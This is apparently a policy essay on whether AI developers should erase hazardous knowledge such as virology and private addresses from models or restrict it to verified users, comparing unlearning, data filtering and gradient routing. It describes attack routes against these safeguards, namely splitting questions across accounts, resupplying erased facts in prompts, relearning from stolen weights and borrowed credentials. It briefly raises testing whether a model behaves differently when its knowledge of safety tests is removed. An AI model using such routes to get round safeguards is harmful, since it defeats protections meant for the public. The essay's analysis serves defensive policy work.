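
Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence that limits the expected leakage makes the model less useful to honest users. One such defence randomly returns an empty answer, with a probability that depends on how much the answers could leak in the worst case. Its guarantee covers a limited number of questions, so an attacker with ten accounts might get ten times as much information.

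Verification makes this trade-off less severe for approved virologists. It also ties each account to a real person, which makes it harder for an attacker to spread the questions over many accounts. It doesn't help when the smaller answers are available to everyone, or when the attacker gets some of them from another company's model.

Erasing only the final answer doesn't stop the attack either, because the attacker never asks for it. The developer would also have to erase the smaller answers. The salary averages allow the same kind of attack.

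### Resupplying the missing knowledge

If a model lacks some knowledge, a user may be able to put it in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that even exact unlearning can't prevent this. In the paper's example, a developer wants to stop a model from reasoning about tigers. The model has also learned that cats have ears, eyes and a tail, and that zebras gallop and are big and striped. After the developer erases everything about tigers, a user can describe a tiger as a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to erase "striped" too, which would damage what the model has learned about zebras.

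Shumailov and colleagues conclude that providers need filters even after perfect erasure, but expect the filters to be imperfect too. Refusals can also help an attacker, for example by revealing which chemical recipes are worth looking for. They ran no experiment, but the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data did use biology that testers put in the prompt.

Supplying the missing material in the prompt is easier for an expert than for a novice, because the user has to know what is missing and where to find it. A commenter on Roland and colleagues' post about GRAM argues that removing virology still helps because an attacker might have to supply millions of tokens of it. A provider that runs the model can check prompts for such material, but nobody checks an open-weight model's prompts unless the person running it chooses to.

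Shumailov and colleagues leave privacy out of their argument. This makes sense when users supply the material themselves, because a stalker who can type in an address already knows it. But web search can supply an address the stalker doesn't know, so the provider still has to filter the search results or the answer.

### Insiders

Some of a provider's employees can add a name to the list of entitled users, turn off a classifier, attach a module or copy the weights. In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. According to the criminal complaint, he was near the room nearly a dozen times in a month, although he had no authority to enter it (*FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room*, Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, 2026). The allegations concern conversations rather than weights,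 and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

Erasure protects best against insiders, as long as they can't access an old checkpoint or the unfiltered training data. With the other approaches, the provider can limit who may change the settings and require two people to approve each change. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of two-person approval in 1975, using the example of a lock that needs two keys. In the salary example, the insider may be the company's database administrator, who can probably read the whole table without using the assistant.

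### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that 100 malicious users want a piece of virology from a provider with 5,000 entitled users. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the provider restricts the knowledge, 2% of the malicious users obtain a credential, 5% of the rest get past the classifiers, and 0.02% of the entitled users leak it:

- 100 × 0.02 + 98 × 0.05 + 5,000 × 0.0002 = 2 + 4.9 + 1 = 7.9 expected leaks

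If the developer erases the knowledge instead, 3% of the malicious users still recover it. That makes 3 expected leaks, but 5,000 people can no longer use the knowledge.

If the knowledge is stored in a detachable part of the model, malicious users with a credential get the knowledge, and the others get a model without it. If 3% of the 98 others still recover it, the expected number of leaks is 2 + 98 × 0.03 + 1, or about 5.9.

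Now suppose somebody steals the weights and gives every malicious user a copy. The service's checks no longer apply, so all 100 get the restricted knowledge. The one entitled user who leaks it brings the total to 101 leaks. After erasure, the malicious users would have to relearn the knowledge, and if 30% of them succeed, there are 30 leaks.

| Approach | Expected leaks, weights safe | Expected leaks, weights stolen | Entitled users who lose access |
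|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction by the service | 7.9 | 101 | 0 |
| Erasure | 3 | 30 | 5,000 |
| Detachable part | 5.9 | About 32 if the thief gets only the core, 101 if the thief also gets the part | 0 |

Erasure has the fewest leaks whether or not the weights are safe, so the probability of theft can't change the ranking by leaks. But if more than 7.9% of malicious users recovered the erased knowledge, restriction would leak less than erasure while the weights are safe. That seems quite possible for an unlearned model that answers reworded questions, and much less likely for a filtered one. Better classifiers alone wouldn't put restriction ahead, because even if nobody got past them, the stolen credentials and the dishonest entitled user would still cause 3 leaks, the same number as under erasure.

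The ranking also changes if the 5,000 people's access counts for enough. Let H be the harm from one leak and V the value of access to one entitled user. While the weights are safe, restriction causes 4.9 more leaks than erasure but preserves access for 5,000 people. If q is the probability of theft, restriction is better when

- H / V < 5,000 / (4.9 + 66.1q)

If there is no risk of theft, restriction is therefore better than erasure unless one leak is more than about 1,020 times as bad as one person's loss of access. That threshold falls to about 434 if the chance of theft is 10%, and to about 70 if theft is certain. No one is entitled to the home address, so restricting it has no benefit to offset the extra leaks.

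The number of leaks is also a poor measure of the harm to the resident, because one person who finds the address can post it for everyone. If 100 people try independently and each has a 3% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 95%. Lowering that to 1% would require cutting each person's chance to about 0.01%. Similarly, if a model's weights are stolen, the first person to restore its erased virology knowledge can share the retrained model with the other 99.

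## The arguments for erasing and for restricting

Besides counting leaks, a developer deciding whether to erase a piece of knowledge or restrict it has to judge what the knowledge is worth to honest users, how bad a leak would be, and who should draw up the list of entitled users.

### The argument for restriction

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The knowledge has legitimate uses.
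2. Whether a request for it is harmful depends on who asks and why.
3. Verification can tell users apart well enough.
4. Withholding the knowledge from everyone therefore wastes its value without need.

The first premise is easy to support in cybersecurity. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. In biology, some of the best examples are questions that models refuse. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes a colleague's question about saponin, a soap-like plant substance. The colleague wanted to know how it breaks open human cells in a patient's sample so that an enzyme can destroy the human DNA and leave the microbes' DNA for analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds.

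In Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian summary of a TIME article, Peter Wildeford of the advocacy group AI Policy Network supports the second premise. He says that cyber defence looks very similar to cyber attack, and that scientific research looks very similar to making a bioweapon. But the premise isn't true of every request. No job makes extortion legitimate, for example, and Anthropic blocks it even for approved users. An identity check also shows only who is asking, so the provider has to infer the purpose from the person's work and record.

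Some people make a stronger argument on behalf of cyber defenders. They favor a strategy called differential access, in which developers deliberately give defenders better tools than attackers can get. They reason that refusing everyone hurts defenders more than attackers. A determined attacker may use an open-weight model slightly behind the best ones, steal a better one or, with a government's resources, build one, but a hospital's security team will do none of these things.

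The strategy has three levels. Developers promote low-risk capabilities, for instance with subsidies, because many defenders lack the money or skill to use what is already available. They manage access to medium-risk capabilities with identity checks and finer controls. They deny access to the riskiest capabilities by default, with a few exceptions. They favour defenders who can keep a tool secure and whose work protects many others, such as suppliers of widely used software. Organisations without access can benefit even at the strictest level. For example, a government could use a model that only it can access to test a power company's defences, then tell the company about its weaknesses.

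OpenAI follows a similar principle. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says defenders should have broad access to advanced capabilities, but that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The company makes the same argument for biology in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

The argument is weaker for virology. Once somebody fixes a software flaw, every computer that installs the fix is safe from attacks that exploit the flaw. But a laboratory that works out how a virus might evade immunity still has to develop, test and produce a vaccine before anybody is safer, and an attacker could use the same finding in the meantime.

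### Can verification tell users apart?

Imperfect verification is good enough if the value of serving entitled users exceeds the harm done by the impostors and dishonest users who get through. The same check might therefore be good enough for malware analysis but not for work on dangerous pathogens.

The most obvious problem with restricting access is that outsiders can use forged certificates or borrowed logins. The people who reached Mythos Preview in April reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor, an account that screenshots and a live demonstration supported, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The risk also grows with the number of people who have access. If each of them has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 5% with 50 people and about 86% with 2,000.

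Providers can make credentials harder to steal. George Liu, in *OpenAI Trusted Access For Cyber's GPT-5.6 Daybreak-Blue Defensive Cyber Security Model*, describes an email telling users to set up a physical security key by 1 September 2026 or lose access. A thief who has only the password can't log in. An employee could still lend someone the key, but a provider that discovers this can end the access, whereas it can't cut off someone who has stolen the weights. The third premise is therefore more plausible when an attacker would need the model's help for weeks than when one answer is enough.

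Verification also lets a provider connect names with questions. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* objects that the operators of closed services can monitor users, raise prices and withdraw access. A vaccine company's questions might reveal an unpublished project. A provider can reduce the intrusion by verifying only people who want restricted knowledge, or by leaving the logs with the customer, as Anthropic plans to do. However, the less a provider sees, the harder it is to notice an approved user misusing their access. Restriction therefore involves some surveillance that erasure does not, because erasure leaves no entitled users to monitor.

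Researchers in some countries can't get a certificate that the provider recognises. Wybitul concedes this and suggests that providers approve these researchers manually while working with regional authorities. Location can also exclude people, as when OpenAI at first offered GPT-Rosalind only to US businesses.

Erasure wouldn't give an excluded laboratory the knowledge, but restriction can put it at a disadvantage if its competitors have access. This seems to justify paying for manual reviews and widening the list of entitled users, but not taking the knowledge away from everyone.

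### Who decides who is entitled?

Even if a provider can verify everyone perfectly, someone still has to decide whom to approve. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. Axios adds that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep dangerous capabilities from the public while still making money from them. The companies therefore have a commercial interest in decisions they present as safety measures.

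*Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, accepts that Anthropic seems to be acting responsibly. It objects that one private company is deciding which critical systems get defended first, while the public suffers the consequences of its mistakes. The public also has little evidence for judging the decision. Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time in a sample of 198, but did not report how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable.

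The essay also argues that Anthropic's choice of partners, mostly large suppliers of widely used software, left a gap. The model is probably worse on its own at finding flaws in medical devices or industrial control systems, because less of its training data resembles their code. An attacker who knows such a system well could make up for that weakness, so the essay calls for giving access to academics and specialists who could do the same for defenders.

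It adds that the company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models. If those models are nearly as good, restricting Mythos protects less than it seems to. But reproducing a published flaw may be much easier than finding a new one, because the tester knows there is a flaw to find.

Some critics want the government to decide. In Vesti.bg's summary, Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation, compares AI companies to polluters, which don't get to decide how much poison may go into drinking water. The events of June 2026 show a risk of government control. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel notes that the US directive against Anthropic barred even the company's foreign employees from its newest models. She warns that countries that can lose access overnight will turn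 to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which nobody can restrict.

Hurel thinks there are reasonable grounds for tiers, but she objects that outsiders don't know who sets them, by what criteria, or how someone who is refused can appeal. She contrasts two ways for governments to get access to models for testing. The EU's AI Office has powers set out in a published law, while the US executive order of June relies on a classified threshold. She proposes that companies and governments quickly agree on minimum standards, including published criteria for who counts as a trusted partner, and develop formal standards later.

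These critics make a good case for published rules and appeals, but not for erasure. A developer that erases virology from a model also decides for everyone, and no researcher can appeal the decision because the model no longer has the knowledge to release.

### The argument for erasure

This argument also has three premises:

1. Some knowledge could do harm far greater than its benefit.
2. Whatever a model holds will eventually leak.
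3. Erasure needs no continuing trust in whoever runs the model.
4. The model should therefore not hold such knowledge.

Guerra (2026) points out in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists have recently used AI to produce new viruses. To use invented numbers, suppose that making a piece of knowledge available adds a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an outbreak that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, even though the outbreak will probably never happen.

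However, the benefits can be equally large, because the same knowledge might help someone stop a natural pandemic. This makes the first premise hard to establish for virology as a whole, though it is more plausible for a narrow part of the field, such as a complete method for making a particular virus spread more easily. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, accepts a limit of this kind. Many chatbots refuse to say which mutations make the COVID virus more transmissible, and he calls this frustrating for researchers but right.

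History gives the second premise some support. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls on software and data have done far worse than controls on physical goods. Copying a file is easy, and the owner still has the original, so a theft can go unnoticed. But "eventually" could be a long time. If thieves have a 5% chance each year of copying a model's weights, the chance that they succeed within ten years is about 40%. By then, other models may have the same knowledge.

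How long knowledge must stay secret depends on the field. Just Security expects other developers to match Mythos's abilities whatever Anthropic does. It notes that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched the best US models within months, partly by distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Restriction still gives defenders a head start, and a few months may be enough to fix many security flaws. A method for making a virus more dangerous doesn't become harmless within months, so the prospect of an eventual leak is a stronger reason to erase it than to erase cybersecurity skills.

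The third premise holds for a finished model that lacks the knowledge. But the developer will train other models, and each time the public has to trust the developer to remove the knowledge again. The public would need less trust if developers published their filtering methods and let outsiders check them.

### Inseparable, deducible or available elsewhere

Even if all three premises are true of some piece of knowledge, the developer may be unable to remove it without also removing useful science. Roland and colleagues leave this problem open even for filtering. A supporter of erasure can accept the loss, at least in a model for the general public. Wybitul roughly estimates that less than 1% of conversations with Claude concerned pathogens, so few people would notice. The loss would mainly affect researchers, so it makes sense to keep a fuller version for them.

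A model can also deduce or look up what the developer removed. The easier the material is to find, the less extra work erasure causes an attacker. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers, writing in the journal *Science*, proposed that governments restrict a narrow set of new, sensitive pathogen data as they already restrict health records. Approved researchers could use this data, and most biological data would stay open.

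The proposal is mainly about models trained on genetic sequences, but the same reasoning applies to language models. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote it, says that some developers already leave virology data out of training. If the data stays public, other people can fine-tune the models on it, so erasure works better when access to the data is also restricted. Pannu adds that experts have not agreed on a framework for identifying dangerous datasets, so developers have to decide for themselves.

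The most awkward objection is that rival models may still contain the knowledge. After Opus 5.5 refused the saponin question, the two researchers behind bede.im compared answers from Opus 5 and several leading open-weight models. The colleague who wrote the question, an expert in the subject, scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85% and Opus 5's answer at 75%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents, about twice as much as the refusal. One question with one grader is too little to rank the models, but it shows that a user refused by one company can easily go to another.

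An attacker can switch models too, so this objection applies to restriction as much as to erasure. It is weaker when the best model is far ahead on the dangerous part of a task, because its rivals can't replace it. When several models are equally good, one company's erasure achieves little, and each company can use the others as an excuse to do nothing. Only a rule that covers every company would solve that problem, and even then nobody could recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

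### Filtering or gradient routing?

A developer who wants a public model without knowledge of virology can filter the training data or use gradient routing, which collects that knowledge in a removable part of the weights. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, an essay on an online forum, gives three reasons to prefer routing.

First, routing copes better than filtering with missing labels, because a model that already has a compartment for virology is less likely to store what it learns from an unlabelled virology paper outside it. Cloud and colleagues used both methods to remove knowledge of stories about forests. With half of those stories labelled, routing raised the loss on them by about 0.5 and filtering by about 0.3. With a quarter labelled, the increases were about 0.25 and 0.15.

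The essay also cites an experiment that routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA". Deleting the compartment raised the loss by 0.182 on virology text and 0.032 on general text. The probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token therefore fell by about 17% and 3% respectively, so the deletion was far from erasing the model's knowledge of virology. Some of the damage was to tokens that the researchers had not routed, which means the compartment had absorbed related knowledge too.

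The second reason is flexibility. Filtering needs a separate training run for each combination of subjects, so the essay's 16 categories would require 65,536 runs, although real access programmes have only a few tiers.

The third reason is that developers can study a compartment by switching it off partly or completely. For example, they could switch off what a model knows about its safety tests and see whether it behaves differently. Such experiments are useful for research, but they don't help a provider decide who should get an answer.

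One commenter replied that leading companies care most about performance, and that routing had reduced performance more than filtering in early tests. The commenter thought routing's main advantage was practical, because it doesn't need nearly complete labels. They also noted that filtered models were known to resist relearning, but that nobody seemed to have tested this for routed models. Shilov and colleagues have since tested it, as have Roland and colleagues, and their routed models resisted short attacks about as well as filtered ones did.

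If no user is entitled to the knowledge and the labels are good, filtering seems the better choice, because the developer doesn't need a compartment and can point to a training record that doesn't include the material. Routing makes more sense when some users are entitled to the knowledge or many labels are missing.

### The address, virology and the salary table

The argument for restriction fails at its first premise in the case of the home address, because no user has a legitimate claim to get the address from the model. The argument for erasure is strong, because removing one address takes almost nothing useful from the model. The developer should filter such addresses out before training. Retraining a finished model because one resident complains is too expensive, so the provider should block the address for everyone, describe the block as suppression, and leave the page containing the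 address out of the next model's training data. It should also stop the model's search tool from returning the address.

Many virology researchers are entitled to the field's knowledge, and a provider can verify them reasonably well, so erasing the whole field from every model would needlessly withhold it from them. Publishing all of it in an open-weight model would give it to anyone, without verification. The best policy seems to be to restrict most dual-use virology to approved users and to leave out of every model the few methods whose possible harm far exceeds their benefit, though it is difficult to decide which methods those are.

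The company doesn't need either argument for its salary table, because it can keep the table out of the model's weights. The payroll office needs the figures, so destroying them makes no sense. The company can also verify users unusually easily, since it already knows who its employees are and what jobs they hold. The assistant should fetch only the rows that the person asking is allowed to read.

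If the company has already fine-tuned its assistant on the table, it can go back to the model it started from and repeat the fine-tuning without the table. That model never contained the figures, so this amounts to retraining without them but takes only the compute of a fine-tuning run. The company also has to delete the old version and its copies.

### Erasing from one version and restricting another

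A developer can't both erase knowledge from a model and keep it there for entitled users. It can erase the knowledge from a public version, though, and restrict access to a fuller one. For the examples here, such a policy might look like this:

| Knowledge | Public version | Fuller version for approved users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary biology | Kept | Kept |
| Most dual-use virology | Absent | Kept |
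| The few most dangerous methods | Absent | Absent |
| Private home addresses | Absent | Absent |
| The salary table | Never in the weights | Never in the weights |

The policy is coherent only if the public version really lacks the knowledge. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so they don't meet this condition and Anthropic is only restricting access. A filtered model meets it, and the core of a GRAM model might come close. A developer that publishes the weights needs the knowledge to be absent from the public version far more than one that serves both versions from its own computers.

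The developer must also avoid putting the knowledge back. Companies often train smaller models on the answers of larger ones. If the fuller version generates training text for the public one, that text may contain some virology, so the developer has to filter it as carefully as the original data.

Finally, the developer has to accept that the fuller version may leak. That risk can be reasonable to take for most virology, given its value to approved users. But a developer who believes that a certain method is too dangerous for anyone to have, and that every model eventually leaks, can't keep that method in the fuller version without contradicting itself, however carefully it chooses the users.

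A developer can restrict a capability at first and publish it later, for instance after software companies have fixed the flaws it can be used to find, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. If it is unclear how dangerous some knowledge is, the developer therefore has a good reason to leave it out of the first open-weight release.
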